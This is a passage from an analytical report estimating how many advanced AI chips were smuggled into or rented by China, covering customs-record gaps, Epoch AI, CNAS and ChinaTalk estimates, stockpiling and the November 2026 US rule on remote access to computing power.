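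Better data are hard to get, as CNAS explains. American law punishes exporters criminally only for wilful violations, so a seller gains little by finding out where its chips went. Outsiders also cannot inspect the chips at their destination. Researchers studying Russia's supply of Western chips could examine weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had captured, but there is no similar source of hardware from Chinese data centers.

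### The same shipment in two countries' records

When a server travels from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Analysts can compare the two countries' totals. A large gap suggests that someone declared the goods at one end and hid or mislabelled them at the other.

Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI published such a comparison in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. She concluded that the pattern is consistent with about $3 billion of chips smuggled by this route.

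The direction of the gap fits smuggling. A smuggler has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs, because Malaysia has required a permit for these exports since July 2025 and American investigators might one day read the customs records. The importer has much less reason to lie in China, where buying the chips is legal. On 15 October 2026, for example, officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in a shipment declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the shipment had left, Malaysia's statistics would not have counted them as servers.

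Two countries' records of honest trade also differ, for several reasons:

- Valuation. Exporters usually state what goods are worth at the point of departure, and importers add freight and insurance. For something as light and expensive as an AI server this adds a few percent. A resale markup could add more, but even doubling Malaysia's figure gives only $1.2 billion.
- Re-exports. Countries differ in whether they count goods that pass through a free-trade zone without entering the local market. Lawful servers that changed planes in Malaysia could appear in China's records and not in Malaysia's. Some may have held the H20, which China could lawfully import until April 2025.
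- Destination and origin. An exporter declares where the goods are going next, and an importer often declares where they were made. If a Malaysian firm sends servers to Hong Kong and a trader there sends them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records a sale to Hong Kong while China may record an import from Malaysia. A Taiwanese server that passed through Malaysia could also appear in China's books under Taiwan, which would hide it from this comparison.
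- Product codes. The international customs heading for computers, 8471, covers both laptops and AI servers. Nvidia servers normally belong under 8471.50 and separate cards under 8473.30, the code for computer parts, so a server declared as a part moves to another line of the statistics.

Such choices can change the totals substantially. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month. Both figures come from Taiwan's trade administration, so the two outlets probably selected different codes or treated re-exports differently. The difference of about $530 million is nearly as large as Malaysia's total recorded server exports to China over two years.

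Differences in valuation and product codes are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap, but free-zone traffic and sales through Hong Kong might explain much of it. Smugglers also use these channels, so distinguishing them from lawful traders requires evidence on particular shipments.

Malaysia was certainly importing enough servers to supply such a flow. By TrendForce's count, it imported $4.9 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in 2024 and another $6.5 billion in the first four months of 2025. Commentators read the surge as a sign of smuggling, but Malaysia's new data centers were also buying lawfully, and buyers of every kind were rushing to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

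If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers at the maker's price, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. The lower figure assumes H100s at $25,000 each, and the higher one uses Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips for the Supermicro case. If importers declared gray-market prices instead, the gap would represent perhaps half as many. Depending on the prices declared, Malaysia's route could account for between a tenth and a quarter of Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100e for all routes. The estimate from the gap is a useful independent check because it does not rely on indictments or journalists' interviews with dealers.

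### Shipping papers, tenders and serial numbers

Records of single shipments can sometimes identify a smuggler, which customs totals cannot do. A bill of lading, the receipt a carrier issues for cargo, names the sender and the recipient and describes the goods. C4ADS used such records to trace its 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China.

Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New and Elb International, received most of the goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If that trade is among the 50 shipments C4ADS found over several years, it accounts for about two-thirds of their $13.4 million total value.

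Some of the most valuable shipments lacked figures for freight, insurance or weight, and importers had declared suspiciously round values. The missing figures are a fair reason to investigate, because an honest importer pays a freight bill and normally knows what the cargo weighs, but careless data entry could also explain them.

Chinese tender records name the final buyer, but they mostly cover public institutions. C4ADS found 56 chips for late 2025 and early 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS had earlier traced $6.48 million of purchases over several years. Ownership records contain no quantities, but they can reveal a hidden Chinese parent company.

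Analysts can use satellite images of a data center's size, cooling equipment and power supply to estimate how many chips it could run, but the images can't show who made the chips. A large new data center in China is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Huawei's large AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Huawei's own Ascend processors.

A serial number is the best evidence for an individual machine. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had delivered the rack as a sample in late 2025 and later made smaller deliveries to the same customer. Financing documents linked the rack to a site associated with Alice Huang, the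 former chief executive of Megaspeed. Gigabyte says it had every export permit it needed and that the customer, which it has not named, had agreed not to resell to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer to explain.

The rack is equivalent to about 180 H100e if each of its chips counts for as much as a B200. The delay in its discovery matters more for measurement. The rack left Gigabyte in late 2025 and became public knowledge a year later, seven months after Epoch AI published its estimate of smuggling through 2025. The Keelung case, whose servers Flying Tiger also ordered in 2025, came to light in May 2026. Researchers who count known cases for a recent year will therefore get too low a number.

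### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 model is meant to include smuggling that nobody has discovered. Every smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain somewhere, and nearly all are sold in some way to buyers in China, so Epoch estimates the total once from the export side and once from the Chinese market, then combines the two results. It gives each uncertain input a range of values. A computer draws a random value from every range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The estimate is the spread of these totals.

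Epoch's estimate of the export side, which it calls diversion, starts with 12 alleged schemes from 2024 and 2025 that total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of the schemes account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power.

| Case | Alleged H100e | What Epoch assumes reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers sold to Company-1 | about 141,000 | Between half and all |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | about 111,000 | Between none and all |
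| Ten smaller cases | about 30,000 | Varies by case |

The Megaspeed entry is the 50,000 imported GPUs that Nvidia's inspections had not found. The inspections had found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 of the 136,000 imported, though Nvidia disputes that any are missing. For the Supermicro case, Epoch counts at least $1.25 billion, more than the $510 million that prosecutors have itemised, because the indictment also alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China.

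Next, the model discounts everything for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that reporting is about 80% accurate (range 61% to 94%). Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have discovered. Epoch's central value is about 25%, which multiplies the known volume by four.

The midpoints of these ranges show roughly how the calculation works:

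- Three-quarters of the Supermicro volume is about 106,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's is about 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000.
- At 80% accuracy, about 153,000 remain.
- Dividing by 25% gives about 610,000.

Epoch's simulation produces a median of 530,000 H100e on this side, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median need not match a calculation from the midpoints, because the simulation draws from the whole range of each input. The model removes nearly half of the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege were smuggled, then multiplies the rest by four. The final number therefore depends far more on the multiplier than on the list of cases.

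| Assumed detection rate | Total implied by 153,000 H100e of credible cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1.5 million |
| 25% | about 610,000 |
| 60% | about 255,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

Epoch's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The central values are almost identical, 25% and 24.5%, so the headline estimate hardly changes, but the choice of interval moves the low end of its range by about 65,000 H100e.

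Epoch based the 25% on detection rates for tax evasion, about a quarter, and corporate fraud, about a third. No data on chip smuggling support it. Epoch considers both crimes better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments through invoices and bank records. That argument is sound for a company like Hao Global, whose books led investigators to months of trade, but weaker for dealers who trade a few dozen chips for cash.

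Dividing by a single detection rate also assumes that undiscovered smuggling resembles discovered smuggling. Very large buyers may be much easier to catch than small ones because they need warehouses, leases and repeated approvals from the seller. If investigators have already found the two largest schemes, multiplying those by four adds several schemes of the same size that don't exist. But the multiplier could be too low if competent large operators have escaped notice.

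The result depends heavily on Megaspeed, Epoch's largest input after Supermicro. The United States has investigated Megaspeed since 2024 without charging it. If the company diverted nothing, the midpoint calculation above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. If all 50,000 missing GPUs went to China, it would rise to about 790,000.

Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. But the diversion side of its own model, taken alone, has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of a total below 300,000.

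### Multiplying dealers by sales

The Chinese side of the model, which Epoch calls resale, multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. It does not draw on indictments. CNAS devised most of this method for its 2025 estimate.

For 2024, both organisations assume that between 38 and 150 vendors were selling restricted chips. The range is centred on the roughly 70 distributors that The Wall Street Journal found. CNAS allows for half or double that because some sellers have no chips and others never advertise. The estimates assume that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, or 17 to 1,000 a month.

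With ranges this lopsided, the sensible midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. It is as many times larger than the low end as it is smaller than the high end:

- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- Chips per vendor: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- Sales through dealers: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips (range 57% to 96%) go through dealers and brokers, and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing the estimated 118,000 chips that went through dealers and brokers by 0.82 gives a total of about 144,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

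The number of vendors is fairly well supported, because reporters and CNAS, which searched Chinese marketplaces, found similar totals. The figure for sales per vendor is close to a guess. CNAS reads the news reports as implying that vendors average only about 200 chips a year, which would put the total at about 18,000 chips, an eighth of CNAS's estimate. It uses a much higher range because reporters also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest operators are the least likely to talk to reporters. Both reasons are good, but nobody has measured how many dealers trade at that scale.

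The estimate also depends on how sales vary among dealers. If most dealers are small and a few are very large, as the model assumes, the average dealer sells about 2,700 chips a year even though the typical one sells 1,565. CNAS draws one average for the whole market in each run of its simulation, which makes the range of results very wide. Drawing a separate number for every dealer would make the range too narrow, because high and low values would cancel out. Epoch AI combines the two approaches by letting all dealers' sales rise and fall together while also varying individually.

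For 2025, Epoch widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200 because fewer reporters were counting them. It also raised its upper limit on individual dealers' sales during the H20 ban to 40,000 chips a year, to allow for resellers as large as Gate of the Era.

The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch gives it less weight than the diversion estimate, but the blended median of 660,000 is closer to the resale median. This is because the blend averages a draw from each estimate, and both have a long tail of very high totals, so an occasional huge value pulls the average up. The blend's interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than that of either estimate.

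That narrowing is justified only if the diversion and resale evidence are independent, and they are not fully independent. Five of the cases on Epoch's diversion list also appear on its resale list. Epoch acknowledges that some of the servers in the *Financial Times* investigation may be the same ones that Company-1 bought, since Supermicro machines were popular with the dealers the newspaper described. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

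### Three estimates from the same evidence

Two other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work through 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The table uses Epoch's comparison, which converts all three estimates to the same units.

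| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval for H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
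| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more over which chips were smuggled than over how many. CNAS assumed that about a third of the 2024 chips were old A100s, while Epoch put that share at about a sixth. For 2025, Epoch assumes that roughly half the chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk used, and that each was worth about 2.5 H100s. Epoch's assumption about the share seems better, because the *Financial Times* described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most available model in spring 2025.

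ChinaTalk's total also counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100, although CNAS thought many of them were A100s. With CNAS's mixture, the total would be slightly lower, at about 415,000 H100e.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS's figure, Epoch uses CNAS's dealer model, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. An error in the assumed number of chips a dealer sells would affect every row of the table.

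These estimates change quickly with the news. In October 2023, the same CNAS researchers gave a median forecast of 12,500 chips smuggled in 2024. After the newspaper investigations, their median for that year was more than ten times higher. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment.

CNAS also modelled a route in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips each directly from manufacturers, and send 40% to 99% of them to China. It estimated only a 20% chance that this route operated in 2024, because nearly all the reporting at the time concerned small dealers and shell companies. The allegations about Company-1 and Megaspeed now make up most of Epoch's diversion list, and both describe large purchases from manufacturers by companies with a plausible data-center business.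 If the allegations are true, CNAS underestimated the most important route.

None of these models covers 2026, and the evidence for this year is mixed. Rising B300 prices suggest that fewer servers are arriving than buyers want, and Epoch AI thought in April that the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow. But attempts continue. Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers in June 2026, in addition to the 30 it seized in October, and links both seizures to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, according to Associated Press.

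### A small share of Nvidia's chips and a large share of China's

Several cases now contradict Nvidia's claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Alan Hsu's guilty plea covers 1,776 H100s that Epoch counts as having reached China, Gigabyte has traced a rack to Shanghai by its serial numbers, and a Supermicro contractor has admitted conspiring to violate export controls. But the proven quantities are still tiny compared with the estimates. Hsu's chips are less than 0.3% of Epoch's median estimate, and the rest is based on allegations, interviews and assumptions about unobserved smuggling.

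A more defensible version of Nvidia's position is that smuggling is small compared with its business. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Few manufacturers would notice if 3% of their products reached the wrong customers, and Nvidia has said that illicit trade would burden its business without benefiting it.

The same 660,000 H100e would be a much larger share of the AI computing power inside China, about a third. Epoch AI estimates that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e by buying chips legally and making its own. The smuggled share would therefore be about a fifth under Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling and more than half under its high estimate.

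ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100e of lawful foreign purchases, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and 452,000 of smuggled chips, so a quarter of the total was smuggled. Including the just over one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the total to 2.8 million and lowers the smuggled share to 16%. CNAS's median estimate is lower, at 10% of the capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024. It covers only that year, when Nvidia sold China about a million H20s and large numbers of Blackwells had not yet arrived.

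An official Chinese figure may offer a rough check. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts operations on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to the 1.8 million or so in China implied by both the ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only half as many H100e, which is too low to match even the estimates of lawful supply. It is also unclear whether officials know about smuggled chips in private hands.

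#### What the chips could do

Epoch AI compares its median estimate to the computing power that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025. But xAI's chips are concentrated in a few enormous data centers, while smuggled chips are probably more spread out.

Training a large model requires many chips in one place with very fast connections between them. A developer that ran 100,000 H100e, about 15% of Epoch's median estimate, for 90 days at a third of their peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than ten times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Known sales show little sign of concentration on that scale, since the largest single order that reporters documented was for 4,800 chips. The complex planned near Yiwu in Xinjiang would come close if it received its chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that large clusters would run well without Nvidia's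 support.

Running a finished model is much easier to spread out than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers of eight can hold one copy and answer many users at once. The 2,400 H100s in one order by the broker William could hold 150 copies. If all 466,000 chips in Epoch's central estimate had at least as much memory as an H100, they could hold about 29,000 copies. A start-up with a few hundred smuggled chips can therefore offer a commercial service, even if it trained its model on rented machines abroad.

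Because H100e leaves out memory, it undervalues newer chips for running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips improved most in memory and in the connections between chips. The smuggled Blackwells are therefore probably worth more to their owners than the estimates imply, and the smuggled A100s and H100s are probably worth less.

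The smuggled stock is also shrinking relative to total AI chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100e of the AI processors it makes for Google, three times Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled in two years. If the flow of smuggled chips stayed constant, it would matter less each year to the balance between American and Chinese companies.

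China's own chip production is a more useful comparison. Huawei, the country's leading chipmaker, will make chips equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to Institute for Progress estimates that Feith cites, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as for the B200, Huawei's output is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch's estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is larger, at 480,000 H100e. If smuggling had continued at that rate, it would have added at least as much to China's computing power in 2026 as Huawei's output.

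Even so, smuggling on this scale would not close China's gap with the United States. The Institute for Progress calculated that with no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If smuggled chips made up a third of what China obtained, the ratio would fall to about 21 to 1. If they made up more than half, as at the top of Epoch's range, it would fall below 16 to 1. Smuggled chips would matter far more to individual Chinese developers than the national ratio suggests, because only two of the 22 notable Chinese models that CNAS examined were trained on Chinese chips.

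## Legal routes: buying early, overseas subsidiaries and rented data centers

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies rent just over one million H100 equivalents abroad, more than twice the amount it attributes to smuggling. Before November 2026, they could rent on that scale without false documents. Chinese companies have also bought chips and memory in bulk before new controls took effect, and until November 2023 their foreign subsidiaries could buy chips that the parent company could not import.

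### Buying before the deadline

A new export control does not apply to goods that a buyer in China has already received, so a company that expects one can place large orders before it takes effect. How much the company gets depends on how much warning it has and how fast the supplier can deliver.

BIS itself gives some warning when it announces a rule before applying it. It released its second round of chip controls on 17 October 2023, to take effect 31 days later. The delay gave exporters time to learn the new rules and a month to ship chips before those rules applied.

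The main chips at stake were Nvidia's A800 and H800. The October 2022 rule had covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut that speed to 400 in versions of the A100 and H100, which it sold to China as the A800 and H800. They did nearly as much AI arithmetic as the originals but shared results more slowly when used in large groups. The October 2023 rule dropped the speed test, so both chips came under control.

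Chinese buyers had started stocking up months earlier. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The A800s come to about 32,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion.

Washington then cut the delay short for Nvidia, the most important supplier, telling it on 23 October that the licence requirement applied to its data-center chips immediately. Nvidia disclosed this to investors the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported a week later that Nvidia had finished its 2023 deliveries to China and had hoped to bring forward some of the 2024 orders, about $5 billion of which were now at risk. Early buyers seem to have received what they ordered for 2023 and little of the rest, so they benefited more from having expected a rule for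 months than from the official 31-day delay.

The rush for the H20 in early 2025 went worse for the buyers. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed an export licence. BIS can impose a requirement this way without first publishing a rule, so buyers had no gap between the announcement and the requirement taking effect.

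According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, all before the letter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next. The total is $15.1 billion, close to the reported orders. If these are the same orders, the letter stopped about 70% of them. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by then, so about three-quarters of its stock came from ordinary sales before the rush.

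Memory may be the most valuable stockpile. Chinese chipmakers needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their own AI processors, and China's memory companies could not yet make it in quantity. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were hoarding Samsung's HBM because they expected a ban, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) imposed the ban that December and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with it.

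SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would supply about 1.6 million processors. Each has roughly 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so together they would provide about 1.3 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025. This comparison overstates the stockpile's value because Huawei also has to make the processors. The 13 million figure is also one firm's estimate.

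Finished chips lose value as newer ones appear, but a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lets a chipmaker keep building new processors until the stockpile runs out. The control on HBM therefore takes years to limit production, and longer if the chipmaker also obtains HBM covertly.

### The headquarters test

The October 2022 controls depended mainly on where a chip was going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy H100s and run them there, and the parent's engineers in China could use them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips are "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted place.

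To apply the test, a seller traces the buyer's ownership up to a company that no other company controls, then checks where that company has its headquarters. Where it is registered doesn't matter. ByteDance and Alibaba both have holding companies registered in the Cayman Islands, but they run their businesses from Beijing and Hangzhou, so a subsidiary of either fails the test wherever it is.

Subsidiaries could still run data centers, rent capacity in other companies' buildings and pay in advance for it. Chinese cloud companies and data center operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in the summer of 2026, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). Of these arrangements, prepayment is the closest to buying the chips. If the systems in Megaspeed's records were racks of 72 Blackwell chips, the deposit recorded for Alibaba's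 subsidiary Apex was close to their full price, and Apex in effect paid for hardware it could not have bought without a licence.

Whether such a deal passed the headquarters test depends on the meaning of "for an entity". The phrase could cover only chips that a Chinese company buys or receives, or it could also cover chips that someone else buys because a Chinese customer has promised to use them. Companies generally assumed the narrower reading, and BIS did not publicly reject it until November 2026.

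A deal that The Wall Street Journal described in November 2025 shows how the narrow reading worked in practice. Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. Inspur was on the Entity List, but the listing did not cover Aivres. The servers stayed in Indonesia, and BIS did not then treat their use from China as an export.

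### Renting servers abroad

A customer rents chips in a foreign data center, often for years, and the provider keeps ownership. The customer's engineers log in from China, upload data and programs, train a model and download the file that holds it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled these files for the most advanced models, according to National Law Review.

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of programs on American servers that foreigners could run but not download.

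Large Chinese companies rent openly. *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026) reports that ByteDance has leased servers with H100s in Malaysia from a company called Aolani since February 2025, and describes a larger arrangement between the two for Blackwell chips. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years.

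Besides internet companies, at least 11 Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, according to Carnegie.

Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 a chip. In 2025, a smuggled B200 reportedly cost $52,500 to $69,000. The rental price also covers the building, electricity, repairs and access to Nvidia's support, but the customer does not keep the chips. Renting may therefore cost no less than smuggling, but it lets a customer use thousands of identical chips in one place, which a dealer in Shenzhen can rarely supply.

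#### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

No public record shows how much cloud capacity Chinese companies use. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, she starts with Epoch AI's figures for all advanced chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and subtracts those that Chinese customers could not be renting.

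| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold or deployed from 2022 to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Remove chips sold to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | about 16 million |
| Remove capacity set aside for American AI developers such as OpenAI | about 11 million |
| Sort the smaller buyers that Epoch groups as "Other" | about 9 million |

The 9 million covers the entire rental market, so Chinese companies could be using all of it only if no other customer in the world were renting any. The subtraction also mixes dates. King removes data centers that opened as late as May 2026 from a stock of chips sold by the end of 2025, because operators need three to six months to install and test new chips.

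King's minimum estimate is 670,000 H100e, the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. She thinks the true amount is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. That seems too low for a best guess, because reporters will have missed some deals. ChinaTalk's simulation, which allows for missed deals, gives about one million H100e.

The floor is almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e. King writes that ChinaTalk's figure of one million H100e would increase the computing power available to China by at least 80%. This implies a starting point of about 1.25 million H100e, roughly what Epoch AI thinks China has bought lawfully or made itself. Including smuggled chips raises the starting point to about 1.8 million, so renting would add about 55%.

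ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power Chinese developers need to train their models and serve their users. The result was about 2.8 million H100e, nearly identical to the total from counting chips. About 1.8 million of those are in China, and the remaining 1 million or so is consistent with the estimate for rentals. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the analyst who estimated demand admits to a good deal of guessing and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

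### The rule of 19 November 2026

For several years members of Congress tried to pass a law closing the rental route. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and told the House that the existing system gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House passed it, but it has not become law, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). BIS acted by regulation in November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed.

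BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November, which left little time to buy early. Shipments already in transit could proceed if they arrived within 30 days.

#### The threshold

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Restricted companies here are those that the headquarters test places in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips to which those companies have access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

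12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore let restricted companies use up to 757 H100s without crossing the licence threshold. National Law Review calculated the equivalent numbers for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
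| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At $25,000 a chip, 758 H100s cost about $19 million, and their 95 servers draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company ship each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

Every rental deal of known size is far above the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold, and the Jakarta racks total about seven times it.

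BIS also adds up chips across "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator's ten small buildings on one network count as one data center.

#### Who must check

To show that it had no "knowledge" of a forbidden use, an exporter must obtain the data center's records of screening its customers, including whether any customer has direct or indirect owners in a restricted country. If the data center refuses or cannot provide these records, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

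Checking only the direct customer is not enough, because the restriction also covers a company that rents the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Without that provision, a Singaporean software firm could rent the servers, train a model to a Beijing company's order and hand over the result.

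The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Thailand serves only Thai customers when the servers arrive but later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. This applies to whoever holds the servers at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

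BIS will decide applications case by case, a more lenient policy than the presumption of denial for most direct sales to China. It has not said how many Chinese tenants it would approve.

#### Data centers with Chinese tenants

Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The 90 days apply only to these existing arrangements, although Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* describes them as a delay before the whole rule applies. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. For a company that plans to buy newer chips every year or two, losing access to them could cost more than losing a tenant.

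A second test applies to the same data centers. BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company had remote use of more than half of a data center's total computing power. The two tests can give different results. A data center with 700 H100s, all rented to Chinese companies, is below the 12 million threshold but breaks the older rule as BIS reads it. One with 100,000 H100s and a Chinese share of 40% is within the older rule's limit but exceeds the new threshold more than 50 times.

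Nvidia had told data-center operators in early November that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, Tom's Hardware reports. An operator that followed this instruction would satisfy the one-half test but could still need a licence under the new threshold two weeks later.

#### The exemption and the five countries

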